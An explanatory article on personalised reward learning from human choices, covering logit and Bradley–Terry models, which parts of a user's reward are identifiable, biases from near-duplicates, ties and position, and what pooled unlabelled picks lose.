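# Learning each user's own reward function from their choices, and when it can be recovered

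## What does it mean to give each user their own reward function?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a reward function, which gives a higher score to responses the user likes better. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Standard RLHF fits one reward function for everybody, whereas personalised alignment fits a separate one for each user, so two people who type the same prompt can receive different responses.

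### From a pick to a steered model

Collecting the data is simple in outline. Someone writes a prompt, a language model produces K responses to it, and a person picks the one they like best. The K responses shown together form a slate, and a pair is a slate of two. At the start the responses come from a model that can already follow instructions, which goes by the name of the reference policy. (A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt.)

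Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to choose among four responses, reasoning that someone who has read a prompt can judge several responses with little extra effort. They asked for choices because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Choices between two responses are now more familiar. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a ChatGPT screen that showed him two answers to choose between. Arena, a public site for comparing models, has used the same format with an extra option for ties. Labellers can also rank responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

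Each record holds the prompt, the options shown and the user's choice. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds an identifier for the user, which is needed to fit a reward function to that user's choices.

Turning picks into numbers takes an assumption about how a user's reward governs what the user picks. The usual one is the logit choice model: a user picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Write Rᵢ(x, a) for the reward that user i attaches to response a to prompt x. Then

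P(user i picks a) = exp(Rᵢ(x, a)) / Σ exp(Rᵢ(x, b)),

where the sum runs over every response b on the slate, a included. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states the model in this form for slates of any size, under the name multinomial logit. When K = 2 the sum has only two terms, and dividing top and bottom by exp(Rᵢ(x, a)) gives

P(user i picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Rᵢ(x, a) − Rᵢ(x, b)])).

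This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If two responses have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the user picks it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, with probability 0.88. So a user will sometimes pick the response they like less, and more often when the rewards are close. Real people may not follow this rule, but most of the theory assumes they do.

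The model began as a theory of individual choice. As Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Luce derived a value function for each individual from axioms. Applying one such function to a whole population is a convenience when the data doesn't show who made each choice.

Fitting then uses maximum likelihood. Each candidate reward function implies a probability for the pick the person made in each record, and fitting selects the function that minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability. In language-model practice, the reward function is itself a neural network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes building it by removing the final layer of a fine-tuned language model and training what is left to output one number for a prompt and a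 response. The same method works for full rankings, because a ranking of K responses can be treated as a pick from all K, then a pick from the remaining K − 1, and so on (the Plackett–Luce model).

The last step steers the policy. Training on the fitted reward alone would pull the model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the labellers saw. Developers therefore maximise expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference policy, which measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. Ziegler and colleagues give two main reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward function is still valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic. The problem has an exact solution:

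π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(R(x, a) / β),

where π₀ is the reference policy. A large β leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged, and a small β concentrates probability on the highest rewards. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, draws out a consequence that matters later: the formula reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce, and adds no new ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same formula backwards. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward function implicit in the ratio of the new policy to the old.

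### Ana and Ben

Fitting one reward function to everyone's choices implicitly assumes that, for any prompt and any pair of responses, every user has the same probability of preferring the first. Li and colleagues call this preference uniformity. They say it may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where one hopes people will agree, but doubt it for matters such as style.

Suppose three responses to a prompt differ in two features, brevity and formality, and each response has a score for each feature, in that order. Response A is brief and informal (1, 0), Response B is long and formal (0, 1), and Response C is fairly brief and fairly formal (0.7, 0.7). Each user has one weight per feature, and the user's reward for a response is the sum of weights times features. Ana's weights are (2, 0), so she values brevity and is indifferent to formality. Ben's are (0, 2). Kang's paper on personalised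 alignment defines rewards in the same way, with features shared by all users and weights specific to each user.

| Response | Features (brevity, formality) | Ana's reward | Ana picks it | Ben's reward | Ben picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.59 | 1 |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.4 |

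The pick probabilities assume the user chooses from all three options. For Ana, the exponentials of 2, 0 and 1.4 are about 7.39, 1 and 4.06. Dividing each by their sum, about 12.44, gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33.

Averaging the two users' rewards ranks C first, although C is neither user's best response. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and β is 0.5. A policy steered by Ana's own reward then gives her A about 76% of the time. A policy steered by the average reward gives her C about 53% of the time and A only 24%, which lowers her expected reward from about 1.84 to 1.21. Ben's expected reward falls by the same amount, by symmetry.

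The average is still a sensible target when one policy has to serve everybody, either because the system cannot tell users apart or because a common answer matters more than individual taste. Shirali and colleagues argue for it in that case. But averaging does not always favour a compromise. In one of their examples, there are two equally common types of user. The first type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response wins, even though it is the first type's least favourite. C wins for Ana and Ben only because it gives each of them most of what they want.

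Ana and Ben value different things, and neither is mistaken, because no further fact about the responses would show Ben that A is really better than B. If A and B were different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least one of the two users would be wrong, and separate reward functions would be a poor way to handle the disagreement. In this sense Ana and Ben have different truths, but the theory uses "a truth" to mean one complete candidate for how things really are, made up of the shared features and every user's weights. Ana's weights (2, 0) and Ben's weights (0, 2) therefore belong to a single truth. A rival truth might give Ana (2, 0) and Ben (1, 1), and the purpose of collecting choices is to tell such candidates apart.

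Disagreement on a slate is weak evidence that users differ in this way. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, compared with 25% for random picking, although they had a similar understanding of the task. Some of the disagreement could come from differing taste and some from noise. Under the logit model, a second user with exactly Ana's weights, choosing independently from the full slate, would agree with her only 47% of the time, while Ana and Ben would agree 20% of the time. Separating a difference in reward from ordinary inconsistency therefore takes many picks, labelled by user.

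### Four things one might want to recover

Suppose a method estimates Ana's three rewards. Whether the estimate is good enough depends on its intended use, and we can judge it by at least four standards.

The exact reward, meaning the numbers 2, 0 and 1.4, is the most demanding to recover, and choices are not enough to recover it. If Ana's rewards were 5, 3 and 4.4, she would pick A, B and C with the same probabilities as before, because the extra 3 cancels in the logit formula. Kang states the general result as a lemma in the paper on personalised alignment. Adding the same amount to a user's reward for every response to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities, the steered policy and the best response unchanged.

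Because such shifts are harmless, they suggest a second target, which is to recover all the differences in reward between responses. Steering a policy under the KL penalty requires these differences. Rescaling, however, is not harmless. Doubling Ana's rewards to 4, 0 and 2.8 would raise her chance of picking A from 59% to 76%, and would also change the steered policy unless β doubled too.

For other purposes the ranking is enough. Ana's ranking is A, C, B, and the doubled rewards give the same order. A system that sorts several drafts for her needs only this ranking, and one that shows her a single draft needs only the best response, A.

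| Estimate of Ana's rewards for A, B, C | Exact reward | Up to harmless changes | Ranking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1.4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5, 3, 4.4 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4, 0, 2.8 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 0.5, 0.2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1, 0, 1.5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Kang argues in the paper on greedy methods that earlier guarantees looked pessimistic because they measured how fast training recovers the whole randomised policy, while many applications only need to identify the best response. This seems right for a system that draws several responses and returns the top-scoring one. It applies less when users receive responses sampled from the randomised policy, since the probabilities of the lower-ranked responses then affect what they see.

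A selector is a rule that returns, for each user and prompt, the response with the highest reward under a given reward function. It returns A for Ana and B for Ben under their true rewards, but C for both under the average reward. It chooses only from the support, which is the set of responses that the reference policy can produce for that prompt. If the reference policy could never produce A, Ana's best response would be C, and a selector that returned C would count as perfect even if she would have much preferred A.

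Regret is the reward a user loses when the selector doesn't return their best response. It is the true reward of the best response minus that of the returned one, averaged over prompts and users. Ana loses 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 if the selector returns C, and 2 if it returns B. The estimate 1, 0.5, 0.2 has zero regret because it ranks her best response first, even though all three numbers are wrong and it places B above C.

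A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that no two different values would produce the same data even in unlimited supply. Ana's exact rewards are not identifiable, since 2, 0, 1.4 and 5, 3, 4.4 produce the same choice probabilities. Her reward differences are identifiable if she follows the logit model and sees the full slate often enough. For example, the logarithm of the ratio of her pick probabilities for A and C is 0.6, which is the difference between the two rewards. The differences also determine the ranking and the best response, but data too poor to determine Ana's reward function may still determine which response to give her. Being identifiable does not mean that a quantity can be learned from little data. Ana's differences are identifiable from full slates, but after a single pick there is a 41% chance that the response she chose was not her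 favourite.

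## What can one user's choices reveal about that user's reward?

Suppose Ana picks from an unlimited number of slates, every record carries her name, and she follows the logit choice model exactly. An analyst would then know her pick probabilities without error, and more picks would not resolve any remaining uncertainty about her reward function.

This leftover uncertainty is sometimes harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions equivalent for a data source if they would generate the same data, and equivalent for an application if they lead to the same outcome. The data are good enough when the first equivalence guarantees the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same definitions for inferring rewards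 from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, which is a more complex case than a single pick from a slate.

### An unknown constant for each prompt

A constant added to all of Ana's rewards for a prompt cancels out of her pick probabilities, as it did when 2, 0 and 1.4 became 5, 3 and 4.4. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Ana's choices therefore cannot show whether she gets more from answers about cooking than from answers about tax, since no slate contains both. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that the constant can also be random. If a good mood raises her reward for every response equally, her picks stay the same.

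A convention is enough to fix the constant. Kang centres each reward on the reference policy, by subtracting the average reward of the responses that this policy produces:

R̄ᵢ(x, a) = Rᵢ(x, a) − E[Rᵢ(x, a′)], with a′ drawn from π₀(· | x).

If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, Ana's average reward is 1.13 and her centred rewards are 0.87, −1.13 and 0.27. Rewards of 5, 3 and 4.4 give the same centred rewards. A centred reward of zero means Ana likes the response as much as she likes the reference policy's responses on average, so the −1.13 for B doesn't mean she dislikes B in any absolute sense. Under a different reference policy, all three centred rewards would shift by the same amount.

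### Strong preferences or steady choices?

Scale is a harder problem. Let Ana pick a over b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, a) − R(x, b)] / τ)),

where the temperature τ measures how erratic her choices are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a worked figure. If a labeller picks the better option of a pair 90% of the time, doubling the temperature brings this down to 75%, and halving the difference in reward would do exactly the same. Choices depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on merging models to suit a user, puts the point in terms of the user's weights w: the pairs (w, τ) and (cw, cτ) give identical choice probabilities for every positive c.

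The usual logit formula avoids the ambiguity by setting the noise level τ to 1 for everybody, so Ana's rewards are measured in units of her own noise. This is why her reward differences counted as identifiable earlier. The ambiguity returns when a model must also learn the noise level, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows for rewards with normally distributed noise.

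The scale of Ana's reward hardly matters for deciding what to show her. Rescaling the reward keeps A ranked first, and the developer can adjust β to offset the effect on the steered policy. But if the developer uses one β for everyone, users who choose more consistently will get more concentrated policies.

Fixing τ at 1 for every user distorts comparisons between users. Suppose Ben cares about formality as much as Ana cares about brevity, but chooses with a third of her temperature. His fitted weights are then (0, 6) instead of (0, 2). The average rewards of A, B and C become 1, 3 and 2.8, so B, Ben's favorite, overtakes C as the best common answer only because Ben chooses more consistently. Averaging regret over users has the same problem, because it adds Ana's regret to Ben's even though the two are in different units.

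People may well differ by this much. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing (2026), *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that the steepness of the curve relating choices to the size of the difference varied sixfold across evaluators. Judging prose is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to vary less when they do it.

*The Missing Coefficients* fixes the scale by requiring weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Ana's weights become (1, 0) with a temperature of 0.5, and those of Ben, who is steadier, become (0, 1) with a temperature of about 0.17. This assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total, which no choice data could confirm or refute. Asking extra questions provides more information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* adds two anchor questions about each response on its own, and proves that the two answer probabilities determine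 both the average reward and the noise level on the support. Even so, comparing Ana with Ben would require them to understand the anchors in the same way.

### From equal choices to equal rewards

Once the noise level is fixed and the rewards are centred, Ana's choices determine her reward for every response in the reference policy's support. Kang proves this as Lemma E.5 in the paper on personalised alignment. If a centred candidate Q predicts picks from slates of reference-policy responses exactly as well as the centred true reward function R does, then Q and R agree on every response in the support, for almost every prompt and user.

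The proof uses the loss that maximum-likelihood fitting minimises. Q's loss exceeds R's by the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities they imply. If the two losses are equal, that average is zero. Because a KL divergence is never negative, it must then be zero on almost every slate, so Q and R imply the same choice probabilities on those slates.

Now fix Ana and one prompt, and write h(a) = Q(x, a) − R(x, a) for the candidate's error. Take the first two responses on a slate, a₁ and a₂. The odds of picking a₁ rather than a₂ are exp(R(x, a₁) − R(x, a₂)) under the truth and exp(Q(x, a₁) − Q(x, a₂)) under the candidate. Since the odds are equal,

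exp(h(a₁) − h(a₂)) = 1, so h(a₁) = h(a₂).

The slate's responses are independent draws from the reference policy, so two independent draws have the same error h with probability 1. The average of (h(a₁) − h(a₂))², which is twice the variance of h, is therefore zero, and h equals some constant c. Q and R are both centred to average zero under the reference policy, so h also averages zero and c = 0.

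The argument so far still allows h to be non-zero on a set of responses that has probability zero. If there are only finitely many possible responses, this can't happen within the support, because every response there has positive probability. Kang also allows a continuum of responses. In that case, if h were non-zero at some response in the support, then by continuity it would be non-zero throughout a small neighbourhood of that response. The reference policy gives every such neighbourhood positive probability, so h would be non-zero with positive probability, which the proof has already ruled out.

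Rewards that agree on the support give the same best response, so regret is zero. No step of this argument compares Ana with anyone else, so her centred rewards are identifiable from enough of her own labelled picks, whatever other users are like. Other users' data can reduce the number of picks needed from her.

### Responses that Ana never compares

The lemma doesn't cover responses outside the reference policy's support, and without further assumptions, Ana's choices don't reveal her reward for them either. If the reference policy never produces B, her reward for B could be 0 or 100 and her choices would be the same.

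Features can extend the reach of the data, but only in directions that the slates vary. Suppose Ana sees only A, with features (1, 0), and C, with features (0.7, 0.7). Her picks reveal one number, the difference in reward of 0.6, and so one equation for her two weights:

0.3 × (brevity weight) − 0.7 × (formality weight) = 0.6.

Her true weights (2, 0) satisfy it, and so do (−2.67, −2), the weights of someone who dislikes both brevity and formality. That person would choose between A and C exactly as Ana does, but their favourite of the three responses would be B.

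*The Missing Coefficients* rules this out by requiring the differences in features between compared responses to span every direction of the feature space. Adding B to Ana's slates would meet this requirement, as would adding slates for other prompts if her weights are the same across prompts. The non-negativity constraint also helps, because every non-negative solution of the equation puts more weight on brevity than on formality, so A beats B. But the constraint would mislead an analyst about a user who dislikes brevity.

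Without features, only comparisons can link the responses' rewards. Suppose Ana compares A with B, and C with a fourth response D, but never compares across the two pairs. Adding 10 to her rewards for C and D would change none of her pick probabilities, so we cannot tell from her choices which pair contains her best response. One comparison across the pairs, repeated often enough, would settle how the two pairs' rewards compare. In general, if we draw a point for each response and a line between any two that appear on the same slate, the graph must be connected for her choices to determine all her rewards up to a single added constant.

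Slates drawn independently from the reference policy eventually meet this condition, because any two responses in the support will at some point appear together. A fixed dataset may not meet it. With limited data the requirement is also stricter. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a finite set of items, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. If response A has won all five of its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward goes up, so the fit has no finite solution.

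A connected graph that contains a loop also lets us test the model. Xing proves that a reward function can exactly reproduce a set of pairwise probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Ana's log-odds are 0.6 for A over C, 1.4 for C over B and −2 for B over A, which sum to zero. If they had summed to 0.5, no three rewards could have reproduced her choice probabilities exactly.

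### What larger slates add

The proof of Lemma E.5 uses only two responses from each slate. For a labelled user who follows the logit model, pairs therefore identify everything that slates of three do. When shown only A and C, Ana picks A 65% of the time, which gives the same reward difference of 0.6 as the full slate.

Larger slates make each pick more informative. Kang derives a lower bound on how sharply an average slate separates two candidate reward functions, and the bound depends on the slate size K only through the factor (K − 1)/K. This factor is 1/2 for a pair, 2/3 for a slate of three and 3/4 for a slate of four. By this measure, a pick from three is a third more informative than a pick from two, and no slate is more than twice as informative as a pair. If reading responses takes most of the effort, pairs are slightly better, because the factor per response is 0.25 for a pair and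 0.22 for a slate of three.

### Near-duplicate responses

All this depends on the logit model, which Lambert describes as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Some departures from the model only make the reward estimate less precise, but others bias it, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove that bias.

The logit model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio of the probabilities of picking two responses does not depend on what else is on the slate. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why this is implausible for text. Suppose people are equally likely to favour dogs or cats, and a slate offers "dog", "cat" and "feline". If the three words have equal rewards, the logit model gives each a probability of one third, but adding a synonym for "cat" should not make people less likely to pick "dog". Cherapanamjeri and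 colleagues retell the classical version of this objection, which uses red and blue buses.

Under the logit model, adding a copy of C to Ana's slate lowers her chance of picking A from 59% to 45%. It would be more natural for Ana to choose among the three distinct responses as before and, if she chose C, to pick one of its two copies at random. The table shows the result of fitting the logit model to picks made in this more natural way.

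| Slate and behaviour | A | B | C | Fitted reward of A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Extra copy of C, logit model holds | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 each | 0.60 |
| Extra copy of C, Ana treats copies as one | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.16 each | 1.29 |
| Extra copy of A, Ana treats copies as one | 0.30 each | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the copies of A split its votes, so C gets the most. The selector would then return the wrong response for Ana, even with unlimited data.

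Copies of a favourite are a realistic possibility, because a decent reference policy often produces good responses. Xu and colleagues analyse choosers who care only about which of two categories a response belongs to. With slates of four and a reference policy that produces the first category 80% of the time, their theorem implies that training eliminates that category if fewer than about 66% of choosers prefer it. Their analysis concerns a population, but the same calculation applies to one user who wants the first category on 60% of occasions.

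They also trained a reward model on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single prompt. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators and preferred GPT-4's responses about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred response in around 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in fewer than 50% when trained on slates of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. Because the experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, it demonstrates the mechanism more than it measures how often it occurs. Models may also be poor stand-ins for people here. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between portfolios and found IIA the weakest of six axioms of rational choice.

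The simplest remedy is to ask users to choose between two options at a time. Ana picks A over C 65% of the time however many copies exist outside the pair, and she splits evenly between A and its copy, so her rewards can be recovered correctly from these choices. But pairwise choices don't protect training methods that treat the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to one with 100. The trained policy expresses the preferred idea only 13% of the time, because each of the other idea's 100 wordings gets its own share of the probability.

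Another remedy is to change the model so that similar responses share their noise. The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, and *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) notes that it works best when options in a group have highly correlated noise, as near-copies would. The mixed logit model lets the weights vary at random. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a result that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, meaning any model in which people pick the option whose randomly varying reward is highest. The drawback for a single user is that mixed logit replaces one set of weights with a distribution of them.

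Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a probit model, in which rewards follow a correlated normal distribution. They prove that choices between pairs can never identify the correlations, whereas best-of-three choices identify the whole model up to shift and scale. In the pet example, every pair splits evenly whether or not "cat" and "feline" share their noise, but on the full slate "dog" gets about half the picks if they share it and a third if they don't. Pairs still show which of two responses has the higher average reward, because under normal noise that response wins more than half the time. Pairs are therefore enough to find the response with the highest average reward, but predicting picks from new slates requires the correlations.

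### Ties, order and attention

A user who is forced to choose between two equally good responses will pick at random, and the logit model handles this correctly by estimating a difference of zero. Trouble starts when the interface offers a tie button and the analyst discards the ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses an extension of Bradley–Terry by Rao and Kupper, which adds a parameter θ of at least 1 for the tendency to declare ties. The probability of picking a over b becomes

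exp(R(x, a)) / [exp(R(x, a)) + θ exp(R(x, b))],

and the probability left over after both possible picks goes to a tie. If θ is 2 for Ana, she calls A and C a tie 31% of the time. Dropping those records raises the estimated difference from 0.6 to 0.79. The order within each pair survives, but the sizes do not, so a policy steered by these rewards would be too concentrated. Keeping the ties and fitting θ solves the problem, and a tie is useful evidence that two rewards are close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that DPO's training objective does not depend on Bradley–Terry, so it can accommodate a model with ties too.

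Position effects can also be handled if the designer plans for them. Xing represents them as an amount added to the log-odds. Suppose Ana's true log-odds for A over C are 0.6, and being shown first is worth 0.5. Her log-odds for A are then 1.1 when A comes first and 0.1 when C does. Randomising the order and fitting a position term recovers the true 0.6. Randomising without the term gives about 0.57, which is slightly too small but still favours A. If C always came first and the effect were 0.7, C would appear to be the better response, and more data in that format would not correct the error.

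Randomisation cannot remove some biases because they depend on the response itself. A user may tend to pick familiar formats or concise answers without thinking. Xing shows that the logit model can fit such a default perfectly, so the loop test will not detect it. Whether Ana's taste for brevity counts as a default or as part of her reward depends on how reward is defined. Xing defines it as the user's evaluation after considering everything relevant, and proves that comparisons alone cannot separate this evaluation from defaults and attention.

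Attention matters because a 50–50 split can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the user fails to notice what makes one much better, such as a subtle factual error in the other. If attention is equally weak in every comparison, it acts like a higher temperature and only reduces precision. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of picks needed for the same precision. If attention varies between comparisons, it can distort the inferred reward. In one of Xing's examples, the user is ten times as attentive when comparing the second-best response with the worst as when comparing the best with the worst. The user picks the better response more often than not in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second-best response first. No single set of rewards can match the log-odds for all the pairs, and the fit gives too much weight to the second-best response's large, easily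 noticed win over the worst.

That compromise depends on which pairs appear and how often. So when the model is wrong, near-copies of a response can distort the learned reward even in pairwise data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes the standard that adding clones of existing responses should not change the learned reward function.

Xing found some evidence of such inconsistency in human votes from Chatbot Arena, which fail the loop test by more than sampling noise would explain. But those votes are pooled across many people, so they don't show that any individual is inconsistent. Measuring attention directly would give better evidence about one user. In the perceptual dataset, response times carried information about the size of a difference that single picks did not. Another option is to help the user notice what matters, for instance by pointing out factual errors before asking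 for a choice.

### Tastes that change

A user's weights may also change over time. If Ana's preference shifts slowly from brevity towards formality, an analyst can count her recent picks more heavily. The estimates become less precise, because fewer records bear on her current rewards, but the analyst can still recover those rewards. If her tastes depend on something observable, such as whether she is at work, the analyst can record it and treat it as part of the prompt.

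Changes in a user's weights cause more trouble when they are not recorded. Suppose Ana has weights (2, 0) on half her days and (0, 2) on the other half, with no record of which days are which. She picks A and B 33.7% of the time each and C 32.6% when offered the full slate, so a logit fit ranks C last. With the same mix of days, C beats A and B 58% of the time each in pairs, so a logit fit to those choices ranks C first.

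C has the highest reward averaged over Ana's days, at 1.4 against 1 each for A and B. But on any given day its reward is 0.6 lower than that of the response she wants. Her picks can't show which response that is without some record of the day, because they are statistically the same as unlabeled picks pooled from two users with different rewards.

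## What is lost when choices are not labelled by user?

Without user labels, even an unlimited dataset gives only the share of the population's picks that went to each response in each slate. For a pair, that is a single number, the average of the users' probabilities of picking one response over the other.

Very different groups of users can produce the same choice frequencies. If a and b are each chosen half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the users may strongly prefer a and the other half b. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines what a fixed set of pairwise frequencies leaves undetermined. The disagreement could reflect lasting differences between people, judgements that a forced choice between two options hides, or both.

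### Two crowds that pairs cannot separate

Suppose for now that people always pick the response they rank highest. In crowd 1, half the people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In crowd 2, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B.

| Question | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
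| A, B or C? | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| A or B, then B or C, same person | A then B 50%, B then C 50% | B then B 50%, A then C 50% |

When people choose between two options at a time, their choices look the same in both crowds, however many people the analyst asks. When they choose from all the options at once, though, nobody in crowd 1 picks B and nobody in crowd 2 picks A. A developer would want to know this, because B is everyone's second choice in crowd 1 and the favourite of half the people in crowd 2.

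The crowds can also be told apart if each person chooses between A and B, then between B and C, and the two answers are kept together. Someone in crowd 1 who picks A over B must rank the responses A, B, C, and so will pick B over C. Someone in crowd 2 who picks A over B must rank them C, A, B, and so will pick C over B. One person's two answers therefore reveal their crowd, even though each question on its own still splits 50–50. A random code is enough to link the two answers, so no names are needed.

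The example still works when choices are noisy. Suppose each person's top, middle and bottom responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and everyone follows the logit model. Every pair still splits 50–50. On the full slate, B gets 12% of the picks in crowd 1 and 44% in crowd 2. In the linked comparisons, 21% of people in crowd 1 and 87% in crowd 2 pick B either both times or not at all. The analyst now needs answers from more than one person, but not from many.

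### What the usual reward model learns from pooled picks

Standard RLHF fits a single reward function to choices that are not labelled by user. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, given unlimited comparisons with every pair of responses equally common, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) had explored a similar connection in a setting without differences between people.

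At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response, summed over its opponents, equals the number observed. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank responses by overall win rate. In both crowds above, every response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted function gives A, B and C equal rewards.

A win rate depends mostly on how many people prefer a response, and much less on how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The low-income minority would benefit greatly from the information. Mentioning the grants gives a higher average reward, but the pooled reward function scores a response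 higher if it leaves them out.

The pooled fit ranks responses by average reward in some conditions, such as when each response's reward varies across people in the same way around its own average, independently of the other responses. This describes random noise better than taste, since people usually disagree more about a formal response than about a neutral one.

The Borda count also depends on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose the first two responses are equally common in Shirali and colleagues' example of two types of user, with rewards of 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% then moves the top rank from the second response to the first, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's taste. They also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears in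 comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136.

Pooled fitting can also favour a response that nobody much wants. In another of their examples, one type of user gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, a second type 4, 1 and 0, and a third 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the other lengths, so DPO ranks them first.

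One approach is to estimate how much opinions of each response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without saying which was which. So the method can detect mixed criteria. It would still miss the disagreement in the two crowds, because equal average rewards fit a set of 50–50 splits perfectly whatever the variances are.

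*The Sign Estimator* finds that the standard way of pooling users' choices gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple alternative.

### Why a third option helps

Collecting different data is another way out. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when anonymous picks determine the whole distribution of tastes in a population. As with Ana and Ben, each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, written β·ψ(x, y), with β for the weights and ψ(x, y) for the features of response y to prompt x. Writing f for the distribution of weights across users, the share of picks that go to y₁ on a slate is

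∫ [exp(β·ψ(x, y₁)) / Σⱼ exp(β·ψ(x, yⱼ))] f(β) dβ.

The question is whether these shares, taken over every possible combination of features, identify f.

Their negative result is that f is not identifiable from one pairwise pick per user, even with infinitely many users. Suppose half the users have weights β and the other half −β. If the first half pick y₁ with probability p, the second half pick it with probability 1 − p, so the overall share picking y₁ is always 50%. This holds for any β, so a crowd split over brevity produces the same overall shares as a crowd split over formality.

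That counterexample shows only that pairs fail to determine f for some crowds. The symmetry behind it affects crowds that include people with exactly opposite weights. These people cancel out in pairwise data, so the analyst cannot see how strong their views are or even what they disagree about. If everyone values brevity at least a little, as Ana and Ben do, no two people are exact opposites and nothing cancels. Pairs with sufficiently varied features then determine f, at least when the weights are bounded.

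The positive result covers one pick per user from a slate of three or more. Chidambaram and colleagues take it from econometrics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved it for consumers choosing among products. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

- The slate has at least three options.
- The distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails. Formally, if mₗ is the average of ‖β‖ˡ, every mₗ is finite and the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l diverges (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it.
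- The features of the options vary freely within some region around zero.
- A user's weights are independent of the features of the responses that the user sees.

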